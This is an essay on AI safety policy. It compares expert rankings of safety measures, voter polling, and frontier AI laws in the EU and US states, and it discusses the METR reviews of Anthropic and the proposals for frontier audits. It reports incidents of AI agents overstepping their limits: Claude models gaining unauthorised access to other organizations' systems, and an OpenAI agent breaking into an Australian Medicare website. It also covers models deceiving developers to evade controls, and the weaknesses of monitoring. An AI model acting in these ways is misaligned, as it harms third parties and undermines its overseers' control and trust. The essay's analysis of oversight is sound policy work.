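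The exact order means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its score would have dropped to 19.83, putting it third. The survey covered 105 areas, and O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to rate only the ones they knew well, so many respondents were in effect judging whether their own field deserved funding. Unsurprisingly, 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area that was both important and ready for progress.

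Eight other areas scored high on importance but seemed too hard to tackle with $10 million over two years. They included understanding what happens inside a model and several kinds of security engineering, such as controlling access to model weights. Ranking areas by quick returns can place such work low on the list even when it is very important.

### How much do experts expect mitigation to achieve?

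*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, ranks risks rather than safety measures. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in its three-round Delphi study. Each expert estimated how much harm particular risks would do over the next five years, first if organizations and governments carried on as they were, and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

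"Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Without new efforts, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new efforts | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
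| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

On these figures, sensible efforts would cut some of the worst risks by nearly half or more but still leave a great deal of danger. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described those efforts only briefly, so one expert may have imagined mandatory audits and another a few voluntary promises. The results therefore can't show which measures would reduce the risks. The same people also estimated both scenarios, and someone who has just put a risk at 20% will naturally give a lower number when told to imagine that governments are trying to reduce it.

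There are also reasons to be cautious about the absolute numbers. American agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more, so a million deaths would count as a loss of at least $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who expected an expensive wave of cybercrime could have given the same answer as one who expected mass killing. The panelists were also specialists in AI risk, and in earlier research such specialists have often given much higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records.

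The experts assigned the highest responsibility for dealing with most of the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and much less to users and the public. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, concludes that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement behind it. That is a reasonable inference from what the experts said about competition, but nobody asked them to compare rules with voluntary standards. RAND's experts did compare them and preferred voluntary standards.

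### What the expert surveys can't tell a lawmaker

None of these studies measured whether a safety measure prevented any harm. This was hard to avoid because few of the measures had a track record. The 91% figure for incident reporting is the share of people who expected it to help, not an estimate of how well it works. It would be just as high if they all expected it to help only a little.

Agreement among the surveys is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the field is small and the same people can answer several of them. Fifty-seven of Uuk's respondents chose to have their names published. At least eight of them also co-wrote the MIT study, and many of that study's authors sat on its panel. O'Brien, who led the survey of research priorities, is also among the 57.

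AI expertise may not be the most useful qualification for judging these measures. Whether audits work depends a good deal on who pays the auditor, and whether people report near misses depends on what happens to those who do. A former accident investigator or bank examiner could say more about both than most AI researchers. Schuett and colleagues recognised this gap in 2023 and suggested including experts from aviation and nuclear power in later surveys.

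RAND's survey, answered in early 2025, still appears to be the latest substantial expert ranking of the measures themselves. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study on how effective and practical different mitigations are. That study would need a new list of measures, because Uuk's team dropped an item about internal use from its first long list before settling on the final 27. Its respondents therefore never rated an item on internal use, which has since become one of the main worries about frontier models.

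### What American voters prefer

Most voters know far less than experts about the details, but they can say what kind of policy they want. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. When the only options were a ban or no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%.

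Voters also supported several measures that the experts favoured. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support and 13% opposition, and about seven in ten Democrats and Republicans supported whistleblower protections. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, a question on which the expert surveys had conflicting results. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%.

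The institute ran the poll itself, and the poll's title makes the intended message clear. The wording probably helped the standards option, which included guardrails to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Few people will choose against preventing biological weapons, and the no-regulation option held only users responsible for illegal activity. The respondents came from online panels that people join by choice, so the stated margin of error of 4.2 points is somewhat too low.

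Still, the wording is unlikely to explain a 70-point lead. Across eight differently worded questions, support for oversight ranged from 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78%. Voters' answers also depended on the alternative they were offered. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was allowing them with no AI rules, but fell to 38% when the alternative was allowing them with guardrails.

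The most popular idea in the poll, with 86% agreement, was a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. It wasn't among the 27 measures that Uuk's experts considered. The question gave no details of how the switch would work, who could use it or what it would cost. The AI Policy Institute itself notes that researchers regard reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem.

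## Which safety measures do laws and official agreements require?

Legislators have mostly required what the leading developers were already doing. CSIS compared nine US, European and industry frameworks for frontier AI and found that all of them include duties to write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks, and reduce them. Legislators have been much less willing to require outside audits, which experts ranked near the top of safety measures, or to require that developers be able to shut down their models.

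| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Signed September 29, 2026 |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Internal controls |
| Publication | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework, and a report on each new model | As in California | As in California | None reported |
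| Risk assessment | During development and before release | As the company's framework provides | As in California | As in California | Auditors check that systems work as intended |
| Security | Protect the model from theft | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights | As in California | As in California | Stop AI from hacking other systems |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | As in New York | None reported |
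| Whistleblower protection | Yes, under a general EU directive | Yes, for safety staff | No | Yes, for safety staff | None reported |
| Third-party audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose it | As in California | Yes, every year | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York | None |

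In the EU, the binding AI Act sets the fines and basic duties, while the voluntary code provides most of the detail. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because they are so alike and developers offer the same models across the country.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires some of these core measures. Under Article 32, developers whose systems are trained with more than a set amount of compute must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The article doesn't require them to publish a framework or hire an auditor. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000.

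### A company's own promises, made binding

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, protects model weights and manages the risks of internal use. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. No official has to approve the framework, and the law doesn't forbid the company from releasing a model it considers too dangerous.

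SB 53's main legal force comes from a different clause, which makes it a violation for a company to break its own framework. Voluntary pledges therefore become enforceable, but companies that promise more take on more legal risk. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. When companies drop a pledge to pause, as several have done, SB 53 lets the public see the change but doesn't prevent it.

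A hypothetical company with $30 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $900 million under the AI Act, but only up to $1 million for a violation in California. The California fine is unlikely to affect the company's decision to release a model, so the state laws rely mainly on publicity.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

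- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

Many serious harms fall outside this definition. If a model carried out 30 separate cyberattacks that each did $100 million of damage, they would not count, despite the $3 billion total, because no single incident would reach $1 billion. If a model gave 200 patients the wrong dose, that would not count either, because bad medical advice isn't on the list. On a plain reading, an attack in which criminals closely supervised the model would also be excluded, however much damage it did.

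The definition also excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, which is a version of the marginal-risk test. But the statute sensibly counts only sources "other than a foundation model", so a company can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. As CSIS summarises it, it covers a single death or serious injury, lasting damage to vital services such as power, a major computer security breach, a violation of people's fundamental rights, and grave damage to property or nature. A developer that sells in Europe therefore has to watch for harms that the American laws don't cover.

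California's AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026, would lower the state's threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). A threshold of one makes sense for reporting, because officials can learn a lot from a single death. But almost any widely used product might seriously injure somebody, so a separate, higher threshold would work better for deciding which risks a company must study before release.

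### When a developer has to report

Suppose a developer discovers at noon on a Monday that its agents have escaped a test and wrecked a power station, killing a worker. The EU's code gives it two days, until Wednesday, to report serious damage to critical infrastructure. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, until noon on Thursday, and California allows 15 days. If more lives are in immediate danger, the states require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

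Now suppose that nobody is hurt and the damage comes to $300 million. The EU deadline still applies, but the company may not have to tell the American states at all. SB 53 requires a report in four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
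- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last of these doesn't apply if the deception occurred in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The first is oddly narrow, because a developer whose model weights were stolen would have no duty to report the theft under this heading until somebody was hurt.

*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of AB 1 from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year, the law's first, met the threshold for a report, even the attack on Hugging Face. That attack had no reported deaths or injuries and began in a hacking test, so OpenAI could argue that none of the law's four reporting triggers applied. The public knows about such incidents largely because companies chose to disclose them.

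AB 1 would add recent kinds of loss-of-control incidents to the list of incidents companies must report, and cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours, or one hour when lives are at imminent risk. The broader list matters more than the shorter deadline, because officials learn nothing from an incident that a company doesn't have to report. In an hour, a company can do little besides telephone someone, though that is useful in an emergency.

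### How audits left two laws and stayed in a third

California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. The state's attorney general could have seen the unredacted report on request, according to a summary of the bill on LegiPlex. Its successor, SB 53, did not originally require audits. Legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025, with the first audits due in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They removed the requirement before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act originally included a similar requirement, which legislators dropped after fierce opposition.

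In Europe, companies also objected that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act, which allows a provider to evaluate its own models. Yoshua Bengio, who led some of the drafting of the code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework." The final code requires outside evaluators unless a model is similar to another that is already safe enough or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it may let a company avoid outside evaluation by making little effort to find an evaluator.

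Illinois kept the audit requirement in its AI safety bill. The bill passed 52–5 in the state Senate and 110–0 in the House, with the backing of AI companies (Governing, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement's late start probably made it easier to accept. The delay gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

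Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking copies. The audit report must describe any material failure to comply, assess the company's internal controls and name the people who did the audit. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send it to officials.

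The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and pass the audit. The audits before deployment that experts favoured in the 2024 survey were closer to an outside opinion on whether the model is safe. Illinois audits are also annual, so a company might release several models between audits. They are still very useful because they could catch a company that says it runs tests and doesn't.

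AB 1 goes further by having the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers. American bank supervisors similarly station examiners at the biggest banks. The company wouldn't choose its evaluator, and the evaluator could follow a model through training instead of reading about it afterwards. But it is hard to find people who understand frontier models well enough and will work for the state.

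California has begun to build a supply of independent AI auditors. SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It is one of the laws described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). These laws set up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models and a state registry of auditors.

Regulating auditors too heavily is also a risk. CSIS notes that evaluators are often independent researchers, and that the Illinois law and a bill in Michigan put legal duties on them as well as developers. Penalties for mistakes could drive small groups out of the work and leave it to large accounting firms that know less about AI.

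### The return of the kill switch

SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, which was one of the bill's most controversial provisions. Supporters of openly available models disliked it because a developer can't shut down copies other people have downloaded, and companies generally wanted to decide for themselves how to respond to a danger. According to CSIS, even the strictest legislators in the European Parliament never considered a compulsory shutdown power for these models during the original negotiations.

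Newsom's broader reason for the veto was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought might give the public false confidence when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53 put those recommendations into law. The newsletter, from a group that campaigns on AI risks, called SB 53 a weaker sequel to SB 1047. The law firm Fisher Phillips approvingly described the change from SB 1047 as a "transparency-first approach."

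New York, Illinois and Michigan legislators also left the shutdown duty out of their bills. New York later removed another strict measure from the RAISE Act, a ban on releasing models that posed too high a risk. CSIS suggests that such provisions disappeared because of industry opposition and a fear of excessive detail, and that SB 53 then became a benchmark for other states to copy.

Newsom's administration recommended a kill switch in November 2026, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, though he maintains that the veto was "the right decision at the time." California's December package includes emergency shutdown plans, KTVU reports. AB 1 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, welcomed Newsom's change of position and told CalMatters that the risks had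 become "so much more tangible" since 2024.

AB 1 gives officials the power to order a suspension, while SB 1047 makes developers responsible for having a working off switch. A good law would include both, because a developer with an off switch can still refuse to use it, and may never have practised the shutdown an official orders. It would also limit how long an emergency order could last, since the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 showed how much a sudden shutdown can disrupt customers.

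### The White House Accord

Federal officials have preferred agreements to laws. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. According to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026), the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said they would develop "robust internal controls." Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

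Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company's safety team and an outside auditor would therefore both check its controls, on a timetable set by the White House task force.

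The Accord requires companies to hire auditors a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards. This is awkward but workable, since the auditors may spend that month learning how the companies work. A more serious weakness is that companies face no legal penalty for missing a deadline or ignoring their auditors. Even so, the Accord will bring in auditors a year before the Illinois duty begins, and it includes outside audits, which the California and New York laws do not.

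### What Congress might do

Federal policy has moved towards testing models before release, but does not require it. After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order that would let companies release such models only "after they've been proven safe." The order Trump issued in June created only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

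Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill to require developers to provide early access 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming that it had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. If a 45-day period had started on the day of that confirmation, the earliest release date would have been October 16. That would have given outside testers six weeks to examine the model, but it would also have delayed defenders' use of it by six weeks.

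The most developed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Its frontier section follows the state laws and adds independent verification organizations like those in laws that Virginia and Connecticut recently enacted. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, its three-year override of state laws would last until mid-2030 and could block the first two rounds of audits in Illinois.

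Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws. It helps companies, which would otherwise face different deadlines and agencies in each state. The administration has pursued the same end without Congress through a December 2025 executive order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones.

California can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal standard must also require independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. Congress could adopt the same compromise by overriding only state rules that have a federal equivalent. The public would keep its existing protections, and companies would have a single set of rules wherever Congress had written one.

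### Where the laws and the experts disagree

The eight measures that Uuk and colleagues' experts prioritised in 2024 have fared unevenly in law:

| Experts' priority | What the EU and the three states require |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | All four require it, but the states mostly leave out near misses |
| Risk assessment before release | The EU sets out a process; the states let companies design their own |
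| Whistleblower protections | The EU, California and Illinois |
| Outside checks on testing | The EU, with exceptions |
| Third-party audits before release | None in this form; Illinois requires yearly compliance audits |
| Risk-focused governance | The EU code assigns responsibilities; the states let companies describe their own |
| Filtering of requests and answers | Left to companies as one possible mitigation |
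| Red lines set by an outside body | None; companies set their own thresholds |

Legislators most readily adopted a requirement to publish a safety framework, which isn't among the eight measures. Frameworks were easy to require because most leading companies already had them. SB 53's findings describe them as an industry best practice and say the problem was that some developers' reports were inconsistent or incomplete. Part of the requirement is also easy to enforce, since anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

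Uuk's respondents could assume that measures would be implemented well, but legislators need enough votes to pass them. Measures that give an outsider power over a release, such as audits, outside red lines and shutdown orders, meet the most resistance, while publication leaves the decision with the company. RAND's experts, who had to consider feasibility, were closer to predicting what would pass in 2025. They did less well on 2026, when Illinois enacted mandatory audits with no opposing votes in its House.

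New York's lack of a whistleblower rule is harder to explain. An early version of the RAISE Act included whistleblower protections, which CSIS calls highly effective and cheap. They make it harder for a company to keep its problems private, but they give no outsider control over a release. California's SB 53 already requires anonymous reporting channels for staff, with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes both as improvements Illinois made on California's law.

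The state laws mostly require an incident report only after someone has died or been injured. This gap in reporting near misses may be the most damaging, because experts valued incident reporting for the chance to learn before anyone is hurt.

### Did the industry write its own rules?

Critics of frontier AI laws often allege regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. They argue either that large companies support costly rules to keep out smaller competitors, or that these companies support weak rules to prevent stronger ones.

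The first version does not fit the state laws well. Their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Illinois can charge those companies for the cost of running its law. AB 1 would cover smaller developers than SB 53 does, but its strictest duties would apply only to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Mowshowitz argues that AB 1 and its companion bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because their meaningful restrictions would apply only to frontier laboratories.

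There is more evidence for the second version. Legislators repeatedly removed provisions that companies opposed, and what remained looks much like the companies' existing practice. Anthropic had published a model framework for legislators, and it was among the least demanding of the nine that CSIS compared. But a company's support doesn't prove that a law is useless. The companies also backed the Illinois bill, which imposed audits that California and New York had rejected. They may have judged that a yearly compliance audit would be a small burden, or wanted their rivals to face the same checks.

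The best defence of a modest law is that disclosure has to come first. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings describes California's approach as building the evidence for later regulation without freezing a useful technology. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* also treats SB 53 as a first step, and says California still needs better evaluation, fuller reports of serious incidents and a response to self-improving AI. This argument was strong in 2025, when nobody knew which detailed rules would work. Unlike the capture theory, it also predicts that legislators will use the evidence to write stronger laws.

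The record so far is mixed. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. The incidents that prompted AB 1 became public mainly through voluntary disclosure, so SB 53's reporting duty produced little of the intended evidence. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a group that sponsors AB 1, told CalMatters that SB 53 may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe." However, legislators proposed a much tougher law less than a year after SB 53 took effect, and some employees of the companies it would bind have endorsed it, which would be surprising if the industry had completely captured the process.

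From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, which will give both sides better evidence. If the first summary contains almost nothing, after a year in which companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents, legislators will have a good reason to widen the reporting duty. Whether they then pass AB 1 without removing its evaluators and emergency powers will be a fairer test of regulatory capture than anything in SB 53.

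## Do the highest-ranked measures work in practice?

Anyone can check whether companies have adopted a safety measure by counting the published frameworks and outside evaluators. Finding out whether the measure reduces harm is much harder, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the measure, and the worst harms are rare. No study appears to have made that comparison for frontier AI. Direct evidence from AI systems or companies supports some measures, while support for the rest comes from experience in other industries or from expert opinion.

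| Measure | Best evidence that it works | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against misuse | They stopped most attacks in large tests | Direct, but about attempts rather than harm |
| Risk assessment before release | Companies held models back after bad results | Direct, from a few cases |
| Third-party audits | A randomised trial with Indian factories, and a few reviews of AI companies | Mostly analogy |
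| Incident reporting | Aviation staff report far more when the law protects them | Analogy |
| Whistleblower protection | Studies of corporate fraud | Analogy |
| Safety frameworks | Grades from a panel of reviewers | Opinion |

Assessments before release have clearly changed some decisions. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, so customers were never exposed to its faults. The evidence is weaker for catastrophic risks, partly because models have become too capable for the tests to measure. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research now have this problem.

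### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has examined Anthropic repeatedly. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

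The evaluators' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capabilities will be a weaker reason for confidence with each more capable model. The evaluators called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, which is a strong argument for showing evaluators confidential material.

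METR had far more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, and an early warning is not much use if the company recognises it months late.

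The public can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. The reason for the redactions is fair, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions. A regulator with the full text could check them for the public.

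Outside scrutiny has had some effect on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, along with an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

METR's involvement had a more concrete benefit almost by accident, when it led Anthropic to find a security incident whose victim might otherwise never have heard about it. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organizations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company told the affected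 parties, widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else as serious.

Four large developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so some outside assessment is now fairly common. The depth of access varies widely. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and worked mainly from benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit METR's summary. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that, since October 15, six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis.

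Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't truly independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. These ties are a legitimate concern, though METR's reviews have not been lenient. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

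### A plan for frontier audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a more dependable system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would also examine the company as a whole, including models that only its staff use.

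Auditors would need access to the internals of the models and the training process, and to records of how the company divides its computing power and makes decisions. They would also interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if an important assumption stopped being true. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review.

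Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so the plan has four "AI Assurance Levels":

- **Level 1** is the best current practice, as of January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives them more confidential information and a view of the whole company, so they depend less on its statements.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

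Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for frontier AI in general and level 2 audits soon for the leading developers. So even a leading developer that passed the recommended audit could have deceived its auditors about something important. METR's October review was based on a single document and would probably rank near the bottom of this scale.

To protect auditors' independence, the plan would make them disclose their financial relationships. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The plan also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

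Nobody has yet tried the plan as a whole. Its contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could all gain work from it. That is a reason to look closely at how audits have performed elsewhere.

### Polluting factories and Enron

The best evidence on auditing comes from Gujarat, a state in India where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 factories and published the results in 2013. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

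The researchers changed the rules for about half the plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment is unusually good evidence because the researchers measured the harm as well as the paperwork. It also suggests a weakness in Illinois's approach. The state will forbid AI developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, but an auditor who fails a client can still lose next year's contract. The analogy with AI is limited because engineers can measure smoke with a standard instrument, and no such instrument exists for misalignment. The researchers also changed several rules together,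 so the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services, so it could have lost a great deal of business by auditing strictly. Congress responded by restricting such consulting and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues use this board as the model for their own supervisory body.

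Supervision has not made financial audits reliable. The board's staff reported that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The staff choose riskier audits to inspect, so the overall rate is probably lower. Still, these failures occurred in a field that has had more than a century to develop its methods, while auditors of frontier AI are just starting.

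### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems.

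Emails released in parliament show where the time went:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach on June 19 (Australian time) to OpenAI's internal record of it, no later than August 12 | Up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency responsible on September 10 | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of the breach | 9 |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. It then emailed an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before disclosing the breach, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the disclosure had taken far too long (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it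 took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the middle delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have known by about August 15. But for up to 54 days the company didn't know what its agent had done, and a reporting law can't shorten that delay. Anthropic took even longer to find its January incident. Companies therefore need good monitoring before reporting duties can achieve much, and governments need someone ready to act on the reports.

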